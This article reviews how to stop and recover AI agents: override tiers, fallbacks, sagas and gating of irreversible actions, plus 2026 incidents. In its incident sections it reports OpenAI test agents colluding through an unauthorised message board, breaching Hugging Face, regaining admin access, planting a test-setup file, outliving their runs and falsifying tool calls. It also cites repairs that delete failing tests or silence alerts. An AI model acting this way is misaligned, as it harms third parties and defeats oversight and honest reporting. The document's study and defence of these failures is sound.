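| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal controller | Fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Impacts are material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

The duty engineer can act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The civic board must give public notice and require a plan for fixing the problem. One suggested threshold allows an override when a protected group suffers at least 1.2 times as much harm as everyone else, relative to its normal use of the service.

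Whoever decides may use only a fallback that the city has already tested. Mushkani compared such fallbacks with ordinary automated control in three simulations:

| System | Fixed rules during an override | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power, during a shortage | Rotate the cuts fairly and exempt clinics and lifts | Energy cut from protected customers falls from 49.7 to 14.2 MWh |
| Heating in a community centre | Keep occupied rooms at 20–24 °C and ignore the night-time reduction | Older visitors avoid two cold hours, for about 1% more energy |
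| Traffic lights | Use fixed timings, with a walk signal in every cycle | Median pedestrian wait falls from 90 to 56 seconds, and average vehicle delay rises from 48 to 54 |

The power fallback moves the cuts to other customers, who lose 62.3 MWh instead of 26.8, without reducing the shortage. All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the figures as relative effects, not forecasts for any city. The simulations compare two ways of running a working system but don't test the handover, when sensors may be wrong and staff may be unsure what the automated controller has just done.

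The three fallbacks could last for very different lengths of time. Traffic lights can run on fixed timings for years, so that fallback is close to a safe end state. Rotating power cuts are at best a controlled state, because food spoils and medical batteries run down. The four-hour limit on an engineer's decision doesn't mean the fallback is safe for four hours, or that the fault will be fixed by then. If the time runs out first, the city should extend the hold instead of returning control to the automated system by default.

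### Manual operation needs practice

Many emergency plans end with staff taking manual control. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilots' inputs put it into a stall, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

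Operators of a chemical plant could lose their skills in the same way if an AI agent chose the settings every day and sorted the alarms. The plant's safety instrumented systems could still shut it down without the agent. Human takeover would remain in the written procedure, but the plant might no longer have people who know what normal settings look like, because newer staff would never have run it without the agent.

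The only way to find out is to switch the agent off in a drill, or in a simulator if a live drill would be too dangerous. A plant could, for example, aim to run for 72 hours without the agent and to be stable under manual control within 30 minutes. If a drill shows that reaching stable manual control takes two hours, the first tier has to hold for more than two hours. Such targets are guesses until they are tested, so it is sensible that Mushkani's proposal requires drills before a fallback comes into use and periodically afterwards.

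A drill should also remove whatever would disappear with the agent. If the agent produces the screen that summarises hundreds of alarms, operators have to practise without that screen. They also need clear authority to switch the agent off without waiting for approval from a distant technical team. Afterwards the agent can return in an advisory role, so operators can compare its suggestions with their own decisions before giving it back control.

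Drills cost money and carry some risk, as the rare shutdown at Husky Superior showed. They make the most sense where a failed handover could hurt people. A company whose agent sorts customer emails can probably let the emails wait when the agent stops.

### When read-only is not safe

Taking away an agent's ability to change things is a safe first step, in recovery-set terms, only if the situation stays acceptable while the agent changes nothing. This condition does not hold in three common cases.

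The first is a lock. Suppose an agent is recording a stock transfer between two warehouses and has locked both database records so that no other program can change them midway. If the agent crashes and its connection closes, most databases cancel the unfinished change and release the locks. If the agent drops to read-only but keeps its connection open, the locks can remain and other programs that need to change those records have to wait, so the gentler fallback does more harm than the crash. Some business software also has its own locks, such as marking a document "checked out", which last until someone clears them. A read-only agent can't clear them because doing so requires making a change.

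A service may also be down when the agent is stopped. If an agent takes a booking site offline to install an update and loses its permissions before restarting the site, it can see that the site is down but can't bring it back.

Deadlines can also make waiting unsafe. A website's security certificate might expire at midnight while the agent responsible for renewing it is in read-only mode. Nothing is wrong at 6 p.m., but after midnight browsers will warn visitors away. To anticipate this, a designer has to include the time remaining in the system's state. No state before midnight then belongs to a recovery set whose policy is to do nothing, because waiting always ends with the certificate expiring.

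One remedy is a small conventional program, with no language model in it, that has its own credentials and a short list of permitted actions. It might release a lock, restart a service or call an engineer. But releasing a lock too early can expose half-changed records, and restarting a service partway through an update can damage it. Someone who understands the task has to write the list before the agent starts.

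Changing how the agent works beforehand is often easier. For instance, it can renew certificates two weeks early, so that a stop leaves plenty of time. Network engineers do something similar when they change a router's settings remotely, because a mistake can cut off their own access. On Juniper routers, they can apply a change provisionally, and the router returns to its old settings after ten minutes unless someone confirms the new ones. If an agent made its changes this way and lost every permission halfway through, the old settings would still come back without its help.

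## Half-finished tasks: completing, undoing or compensating

A router can restore its old settings by itself, but a payment provider doesn't refund a payment unless someone asks. After an interrupted payment run, a person or program has to find out which payments went through, then complete the run, undo it or compensate for it.

Suppose an agent has to charge 1,000 customers €100 each. For each invoice it sends a charge to a payment provider, waits for the reply and enters the payment in the company's accounts. An operator stops the agent after it sends charge 412 but before the reply arrives. Customers 1 to 411 have paid, and the accounts show their payments. The agent hasn't touched the last 588 invoices. Nobody at the company knows whether customer 412 has paid.

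The company could respond without investigating any of this:

| Response | Customers 1 to 411 | Customer 412 | Customers 413 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Correct | May have paid without a record | Still owe €100 |
| Blind restart from invoice 1 | Pay twice, €41,100 too much in total | Pays once or twice | Pay once |
| Blind refund of everyone charged | Get back €41,100 that they owe | May get a refund, or may pay after the refund attempt | Still owe €100 |

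The immediate halt does the least damage on the first day, but the company may later send customer 412 a reminder for an invoice they have paid. Restarting from the first unrecorded invoice is better than restarting from the beginning, though it may still charge customer 412 twice. A refund isn't a safe default either. If charge 412 goes through after the cancellation, the provider may reject the refund because it finds no charge, and then take the money a minute later.

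### A route to the safe end state

The run reaches a safe end state when every invoice is either paid and recorded, or unpaid and on a list that someone is responsible for, even if the company hasn't collected all 1,000 payments.

1. A gate or a reduced-permission mode blocks new charges. This is the first tier.
2. A recovery program compares the agent's log with the accounts and the provider's records. It finds 411 matching payments and one request without a reply.
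3. The program asks the provider about charge 412 and acts on the answer.
4. Someone with authority over the invoices decides what to do about the other 999.

For step 3, suppose the provider promises to complete or drop every request within ten minutes.

| Provider's answer about charge 412 | What the company now knows | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| It went through | Customer 412 has paid | Record the payment |
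| No charge found after two minutes | Nothing certain, because the request may still be on its way | Wait and ask again |
| No charge found after ten minutes | Customer 412 has not paid | Add the invoice to the unpaid list |
| No answer | Nothing | Pass it to a person and don't charge again |

Step 4 depends on why the operator stopped the agent. If the reason was a network fault, a new run can charge the remaining 588 customers. If the agent had used the wrong price from invoice 300 onwards, 112 of the recorded payments are wrong, and the same agent would repeat the mistake on the rest. The operator can't detect this from the log, which records those 112 charges as successful.

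### What the agent has to write down beforehand

The recovery program needs a *durable log*, a record on disk that survives a crash. The agent should make one entry before it sends a charge and another after it receives the reply. If it logged only the replies, invoices 412 and 413 would look the same in the log, and the program would treat both as untouched.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's progress. If the agent saves one after every 100 invoices, restoring the latest takes it back to invoice 400, and it will send charges 401 to 412 again. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that restoring a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not undo emails, bookings or changes in other companies' systems. The agent can therefore use a checkpoint to avoid repeating its reasoning, but it still needs the log to know which charges to skip.

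The idempotency keys described earlier let an agent retry a charge without billing twice. The agent has to choose the key before sending the charge, write it in the log and use the same key for every retry. If it makes up a new key each time, the provider treats each retry as a separate payment.

Keys also expire. If the provider stores them for 24 hours, an agent that stops on Friday afternoon and retries charge 412 on Monday may charge the customer twice, even with the original key. The key's expiry is therefore one of the deadlines operators need to know while the system is in its controlled state.

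### Sagas

A database can cancel a group of unfinished changes by itself if they are all in that database. A payment provider, an accounts program and an email service share no such mechanism. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

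| Step | Compensating action | What the compensating action leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the customer | Refund the charge | The customer was without €100 for a few days |
| Record the payment | Enter a reversal | Both entries stay in the accounts |
| Email a receipt | Email a correction | The customer has both messages |

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If a payment has triggered a delivery, the company should cancel the delivery before it refunds the payment. Each compensating action also needs its own log entry and key, because a refund can time out just as a charge can.

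The designer must also decide how much belongs in one saga. If all 1,000 invoices form a single saga, a failure at invoice 412 triggers refunds for 411 customers who paid correctly. If each invoice is a separate saga, the failure affects only customer 412. A holiday's flight and hotel belong in the same saga, because a customer who can't get the flight probably doesn't want the hotel. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only effects that have to succeed or fail together.

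### Robust Agent Compensation

A programmer writing a traditional saga must know the steps in advance, but an agent often chooses its next step while it works. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) therefore build the saga from a log of what the agent did. RAC sits between an agent and its tools, and the agent's code can stay the same.

1. Before each tool call, RAC adds a "pending" entry to a durable log. When the call ends, it marks the entry as completed or failed.
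2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If the retries fail, it asks a language model to find another tool for the job.
4. If that fails too, it works out the order of the completed calls from the log and compensates them, starting with the last.
5. It gives the agent a summary of what happened, so that later steps can take it into account.

RAC has to identify which tool reverses which. A developer can list pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight" in the agent's settings. A tool's maker can also name the pair in the tool's description in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that agents use to find tools. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to work out the pair, as it did in most of the experiments. Recovery in those experiments therefore depended on the model choosing the right compensation, although Perera and colleagues call it deterministic.

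They compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, which plans a whole task and its compensations before starting. The first tests were customer-service tasks from τ²-bench with failures added. Three further tasks contained failures that the instructions didn't cover. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
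|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail service | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom service | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |
| Machines that break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines that break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three flight bookings, of which the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

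In the service tests, an agent could succeed by finishing the task or by declining it without leaving side effects. SagaLLM therefore scored 100% on the telecom tasks even though it finished only 2% of them, while RAC finished 99%.

SagaLLM's planning could also use a very large amount of computation. When Perera and colleagues removed its limits on the permanent breakdown task, it went through ten rounds of replanning, used 5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations. They report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than SagaLLM in time and tokens on complex problems. But RAC used 176,000 tokens per telecom task, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000, and about twice as many as SagaLLM on the flight bookings.

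The flight task is the closest to a half-finished payment run, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three with GPT-5.4, a model with stronger reasoning. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations explain why the stronger model did worse on some tasks, but three runs are too few to be sure. Caution is also warranted because the paper reports RAC's result on one planning task as both three successes out of three and one out of three, and because it uses a version of SagaLLM that Perera and colleagues had to repair when the published code did not run.

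RAC would handle the invoice run badly without some changes. It would treat a missing reply to charge 412 as a temporary error and send the charge again. Its published pseudocode has no step for asking the provider whether the first attempt succeeded, so only the request identifier would protect the customer from being charged twice. If the retries failed, the language model might choose a second payment provider, which wouldn't recognise that identifier.

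If that failed as well, RAC would refund all 411 earlier payments, because it always rolls back everything. Perera and colleagues reason that a partial rollback is unlikely to help once retries and alternatives have failed. That makes sense for a holiday booking but not for unrelated invoices. If a compensation fails, RAC stops the rollback and reports an error, so a failure on the fiftieth refund would leave 49 customers with their money back and 362 without.

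RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues explain that it would otherwise raise an error over harmless actions such as printing text to a screen. But sending an email also has no compensation, so RAC treats some of the least reversible actions as if they had no side effects.

### When nobody knows whether a call succeeded

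Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, start from the problem of charge 412. Their controller keeps a list of every state the world could be in, given what it has seen so far. It can query a service, repeat an action, wait, compensate or hand the task to a person. After each action *a* and observation *o*, it updates the list *B*:

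new B = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }

Here *s* is a possible state, *f* gives the state that follows the action, and *obs* gives what the controller would observe. The update keeps only the states that fit the observation.

For charge 412, the list starts with three entries: the charge went through, the provider never received it, or it is still on its way. If an up-to-date query finds no charge, only the first entry can be removed. A new charge with a different key would be harmless if the provider never received the first, but would take the money twice if the first is still on its way. The controller forbids an action that adds a violation in *any* remaining state, so it blocks the new charge even if a late arrival is very unlikely. Once the provider's time limit has passed, a second query can establish whether the first charge went through.

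The controller certifies a task as complete only if every remaining state meets the goal and will still meet it after any outstanding requests take effect. This condition is a close formal match for a safe end state. A task can therefore be finished without the controller being able to certify it.

Zhu and colleagues tested five ways of choosing among the permitted actions. They wrote 20 scenarios, including billing, stock updates, expired keys, delayed queries and partly finished batches. Varying the hidden facts gave 37 cases.

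| Method | Certified safe completions | Simulated fees | Total computing time for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | 2 of 37 | 0 | 0.02 s |
| Query and wait before acting | 28 of 37 | 191 | 0.13 s |
| Fixed rules based on what each service supports | 28 of 37 | 192 | 0.14 s |
| Best single next step | 28 of 37 | 195 | 0.13 s |
| Planning up to six steps ahead | 28 of 37 | 188 | 9.53 s |

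With an immediate stop, nine cases happened to end with the goal met, but the controller could certify only two. The other four methods all completed the same number of cases, so planning ahead didn't finish more tasks, though it saved a few simulated fees. An earlier version of the planner did slightly worse than the fixed rules. In one case it kept waiting when it should have removed an old setting, which left no time to activate the replacement.

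The nine cases that no method completed show the limits of clean-up. In three, the service offered no way to check what had happened. Two involved an effect that could arrive after the deadline, and two began with a risk of duplicates. In another, the service carried out an action after the permission for it had expired. In the last, the budget was too small. The controller handed six of the nine to a person and left the other three unresolved.

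In a second experiment, two language models small enough to run locally, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, each proposed actions for 29 of the cases, first with the evidence alone and then with the planner's recommended next step as well. In both conditions, a safety check outside the model blocked unsafe proposals.

| Result | Evidence alone | Evidence and planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe completions | 9 of 58 (16%) | 30 of 58 (52%) |
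| Goal met in fact by the deadline | 15 of 58 | 33 of 58 |
| Unsafe proposals | 317 of 399 (79%) | 123 of 272 (45%) |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |
| Tasks handed to a person | 0 | 4 |

The advice helped most with linked stock updates and expired keys. The two conditions had equal overall results in 11 of the 19 types of task. Even with advice, nearly half of the models' proposals were unsafe, so the external check was essential.

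These results suggest that a company doesn't need a language model to clean up after an agent. Fixed rules completed about three-quarters of the cases, and a rule such as "wait ten minutes, ask the provider, then record or list the invoice" is easy to test. But the cases were synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues gave the controller a full list of how each service might behave, including the possible results of future attempts. Real providers rarely supply that much detail, and the safety guarantee doesn't apply if the list leaves out what actually happened.

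### Choosing how far a repair may go

A repair can do more harm than the original fault, for example by refunding a customer whose goods have already left the warehouse. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that treats every action or repair from an agent as a proposal. A conventional program checks the proposal against written rules and the current state, and only this program can approve it.

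Mnemosyne's response depends on how far the task has gone and whether the designer foresaw the fault. It can reject an action it hasn't yet approved, which leaves nothing to undo. If the designer foresaw a fault in completed work, Mnemosyne can use a compensation the designer registered in advance. It blocks the compensation if other valid records still depend on the step, as a delivery depends on a payment.

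An unforeseen fault has no registered compensation, so the agent may propose a repair to the affected part of the task, within limits on the number of attempts and on how much the repair changes. Mnemosyne, rather than the agent, determines whether each change is reversible, and it blocks repairs that would cross an irreversible boundary. If the repair exceeds its limits, the system goes back to the last restore point by compensating everything that happened since then. With a restore point after invoice 400, it could therefore refund 11 correct payments.

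Mnemosyne also rejects repairs that hide the problem they were meant to fix. If an agent deleted the entry for charge 412 to make the invoice records look tidy, Mnemosyne would reject the deletion unless its rules confirmed that the missing reply was no longer a problem. Chang and Geng tested 20 repairs that destroyed evidence in this way, such as deleting a failing test or silencing an alert. Mnemosyne rejected all 20 and accepted the eight valid repairs in the same experiment.

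Four language models also proposed 40 repairs partway through simulated tasks. Mnemosyne accepted 24 and rejected 16, and none of the accepted repairs broke its rules. In a factory-scheduling test with a machine breakdown, its local repairs changed 7.2 operations on average. Recalculating the whole schedule changed 59.8, but generally produced a faster schedule.

All of Mnemosyne's guarantees depend on the written rules being complete. The system has a way to handle timeouts and failed external actions, but Chang and Geng did not evaluate it. They have not shown how well it would deal with charge 412, where the difficulty is finding out what another company's system did.

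### What current systems can't roll back

Tallam (2026) says in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the gap between design and practice is especially wide for rollback. The proposed architecture, for controlling agents in companies, separates deciding on an action from enforcing that decision in the network, identity systems, devices and data stores. Rollback is one of its six types of intervention, and Tallam identifies three problems that current systems have not solved.

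Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Saving the agent's state before each important action also takes time and storage, and more of both as the agent works with more information. When several agents change the same data, undoing one agent's work can disturb another's. If a second agent used customer 412's payment to release a delivery, the first agent would have to take that delivery into account when refunding the payment.

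Tallam also proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it if the reason for the action no longer holds. This would solve the earlier problem of the operator's stop blocking the refund along with new charges. However, in the same architecture, every permission expires. A designer would have to make the permission to refund last longer than the permission to charge, or someone would have to renew it during the clean-up.

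Researchers have paid little attention to rollback in agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, included a way to roll back decisions affected by stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after that information became corrupted, or what resources it required. By comparison, 269 works dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it.

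Ding and colleagues labelled each work by type, topic, which of ten stages it covered, and which of six properties of stored information it addressed. The stages ran from observing and writing information to auditing and rollback, and a work could have several labels. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels. Agreement was 0.82 for the stages and 0.74 for the properties, but these overall figures don't show how reliable the rollback label was.

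The survey probably doesn't understate how much rollback research its field contains, because many of its searches targeted rollback, deletion and related subjects. But the 6% figure doesn't measure how many agent products can undo their actions. The 435 works include other surveys, tests and studies of human memory, and the survey mainly covers stored information rather than payments or bookings. Ding and colleagues treat their counts as rough estimates. They also note that common tests of computer-using agents check whether a task ended correctly, but not whether the agent could reverse a harmful action.

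### Gating what has no remedy

Unlike a charge, which a company can refund, a disclosure can't be undone. Suppose the invoice agent emails the full customer list to the wrong address. The company can ask the recipient to delete the message and can warn its customers, but it can't confirm that no copies exist. If the agent leaks a password, the company can change it, which isn't possible with a medical diagnosis, but the change doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done.

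For effects like these, the second tier comes too late, so the control has to act beforehand. Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to hold back irreversible actions while the rest of a task goes ahead. It sorts effects into classes:

| Kind of effect | Examples | When it happens | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a database, making a refundable booking | At once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
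| Bufferable | Writing a file on the same computer | When Atomix approves the whole group | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Sending an email, transferring money | When Atomix approves the whole group | Atomix discards it |

For an invoice, Atomix could treat the charge, the accounts entry and the receipt as one group. The charge and the entry would happen immediately, because the company can refund the charge and reverse the entry. When the agent tried to email the receipt, Atomix would hold the email and report it to the agent as queued.

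The orchestrator then *seals* the group, after which the agent can't add to it. It must first wait for every call in the group to return, record its effect or be cancelled. A missing reply to charge 412 would therefore keep the receipt on hold.

After sealing, Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same resources is still to come. Each group *T* has a number *e(T)* that gives its place in the order. Each resource *r*, such as a customer's account, has a marker called a *frontier*, which the orchestrator moves forward as earlier work finishes. Atomix approves the group only if:

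frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T reads or changes

If an earlier address change for customer 412 is still in progress, the frontier for that account does not advance and the receipt is held, so the agent cannot send it to the old address. If the program crashes, the frontiers stop advancing, so unapproved emails remain on hold.

Given 500 emails that should go out and 500 that should not, Atomix sent exactly the right 500. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work completed 53%, which is no real difference with so few tasks, and the other methods completed between 0% and 7%. The main advantage of Atomix over checkpoints is therefore its control of irreversible actions. The prototype runs as a single program,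 and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every duplicate after a crash.

Holding an action back works only if the agent doesn't need its result to continue. An agent doesn't need a reply to a receipt, but if it has to transfer money and then use the bank's confirmation number, it can't continue with only a message that the transfer is queued. The developer then has to split the task and get approval for the transfer before the next part begins.

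A group with several irreversible actions can fail partway through. Atomix may release the first action, and the second may then fail despite repeated attempts. Atomix reports this as a "partial commit" and leaves it to the operator, because no program can make two independent companies act at exactly the same moment. A designer can reduce the risk by putting only one irreversible action in each group and running it last.

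A gate that controls only timing won't stop the customer list from leaking. If the agent finished its work without errors, Atomix would release the misaddressed email along with the receipts, unless the developer had added a content check. Tallam's architecture requires explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensation. It can also base permissions on what an agent has read, so one that has opened confidential records may be barred from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session.

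This rule has to cover tools that appear only to read. A web search sends the agent's query to another company, so a query that includes a customer's diagnosis discloses it before any results come back.

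## Stopping many agents, or the model they all depend on

The company with the half-finished invoice run knew which agent it had stopped and where to find the log. Two later events were harder to handle. In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop agents that had broken into another company's systems and left accounts, keys and programs behind. In June, Anthropic had switched off two models with at most a few hours' notice, and any customer whose agents ran on them had to deal with the unfinished work.

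### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. This happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems.

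OpenAI had already stopped and restarted its cyber tests once that month. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 27 June flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

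The repair closed the weaknesses responders had found, but the agents used a different one. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They had repaired a server, but the larger problem was the agents' behavior.

Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. The attack had also lost momentum because many agent runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once, so the drop in activity is poor evidence that anyone's stop control worked.

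The later response took much longer (times are in UTC):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, informs Hugging Face and blocks new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main research model's family has shut down |
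| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of that model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family, which it had missed |

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Responders also cut off outgoing network access for research tasks of this kind. These measures amounted to a first tier, because they contained the agents without repairing the damage. The second tier included reinstalling compromised machines and starting to rebuild a computing cluster, a database and the storage systems. OpenAI also had to remove files that agents had left in an account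 with another company, and keep copies as evidence.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it, but it needed longer to work out who else the intrusion affected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the company's public account changed. In its first notice, the company said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and three days later it corrected what it had said about the involvement of outside organisations.

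Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new shutdown procedure on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) applies this second limit to the most severe alerts. The monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

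The procedure changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June they let a run continue after confirming that the suspicious activity was real and came from a test. Under the new procedure, the same finding would lead to a pause if the monitoring system had rated the alert severe.

An hour is still a long time for agents this fast. On 11 July they shared stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its servers. OpenAI is therefore building a way to end a test automatically if alerted staff don't respond within a short period. It is also developing tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported the same 30-minute rule and still described automatic shutdown as a goal.

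None of this helps if the monitors miss the problem. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI tuned its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one. Axios also reports tests by Anthropic in which monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

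OpenAI also wants agents to give up sooner on their own. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify for tests like these, because a company can usually run an interrupted test again. Some deployed agents could be halfway through a payment when the same control stopped them. The automatic part of the shutdown could block new actions at once and leave a recovery program or a person to deal with what the agents had already begun.

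### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, available to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

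Customers had little notice. According to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. The company had to "abruptly" disable both models for all customers, while its other models remained available. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. If that is right, customers had at most 90 minutes to prepare, and probably much less.

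It is unclear what happened to work in progress, including whether Anthropic let running requests finish. Suppose the invoice agent had been using Fable 5 when the model became unavailable, just after sending charge 412. The company would still have its orchestrator, log and payment credentials. A recovery program with fixed rules could query the payment provider about charge 412 without a model. If the company had no such program, it could switch to another Claude model, but the replacement would have only the information in the log.

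The models came back in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 30 June and made it available worldwide the next day. It had first trained a classifier, a separate model that screens requests, to block a known way around the safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the models returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still had to wait.

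A 19-day break is too long for many half-finished tasks, and the idempotency key for charge 412 could have expired by then. The new classifier might also refuse requests that the model had accepted before the withdrawal. Even though the model had the same name, a customer would have to reconcile the old work and then start again on 1 July, rather than resume it.

### Coordinated shutdown

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes a way to stop an agent and everything it has started. Lu, of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, designed the procedure for test environments such as the one OpenAI was using. Each step addresses a problem revealed by one or both of the 2026 events.

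The procedure depends on a record of the programs, delegated tasks and scheduled actions that each agent has started, and the permissions they use. Agents must not be able to alter this record. In July, agents passed work to one another through a channel that OpenAI had not provided, so a list of authorised delegations would have missed that work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. The agents' own transcripts were not fully reliable either, because about 7% of those examined contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. A reliable record would also have to draw on data from servers and networks.

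Anthropic was in a different position because the tasks belonged to its customers. A model supplier receives requests from customers' programs but may not know which requests are part of an unfinished payment run, so each customer would need its own record.

When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks and disable schedules. The order matters. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent, so the controller has to disable the program before stopping the agent. Some ExploitGym agents had built something similar, which sent information to the message board after their runs had ended. Agents had also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI could stop the agents issuing the commands, but the program was running on another company's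 machines.

Scheduled jobs would cause less dramatic problems after a model was withdrawn. A customer's nightly job might still start on time, make a shared file unavailable, and then fail when it called the missing model. Switching off the job would prevent this, but someone at the customer would have to know it used that model.

The controller also revokes access. OpenAI revoked agents' credentials on 5 July, but two weeks later responders were still deleting administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves. Only Hugging Face could cancel the credentials that agents had taken from its systems. The Fable withdrawal cut off everyone, although the order was about foreign nationals, because the control couldn't distinguish between users. The withdrawal also didn't affect the permissions that customers' agents held elsewhere, so an agent's payment credential would still have worked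 that evening.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can revoke access more selectively. According to Axios, it can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the operator still needs to know which agents to stop.

Lu's procedure then deals with *persistent state*, meaning saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings that could affect later work. OpenAI's agents left such state on the package server after its rebuild in early July. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. An agent had also replaced a trusted test-setup file with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had loaded the replacement,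 but a restarted test could have run it automatically.

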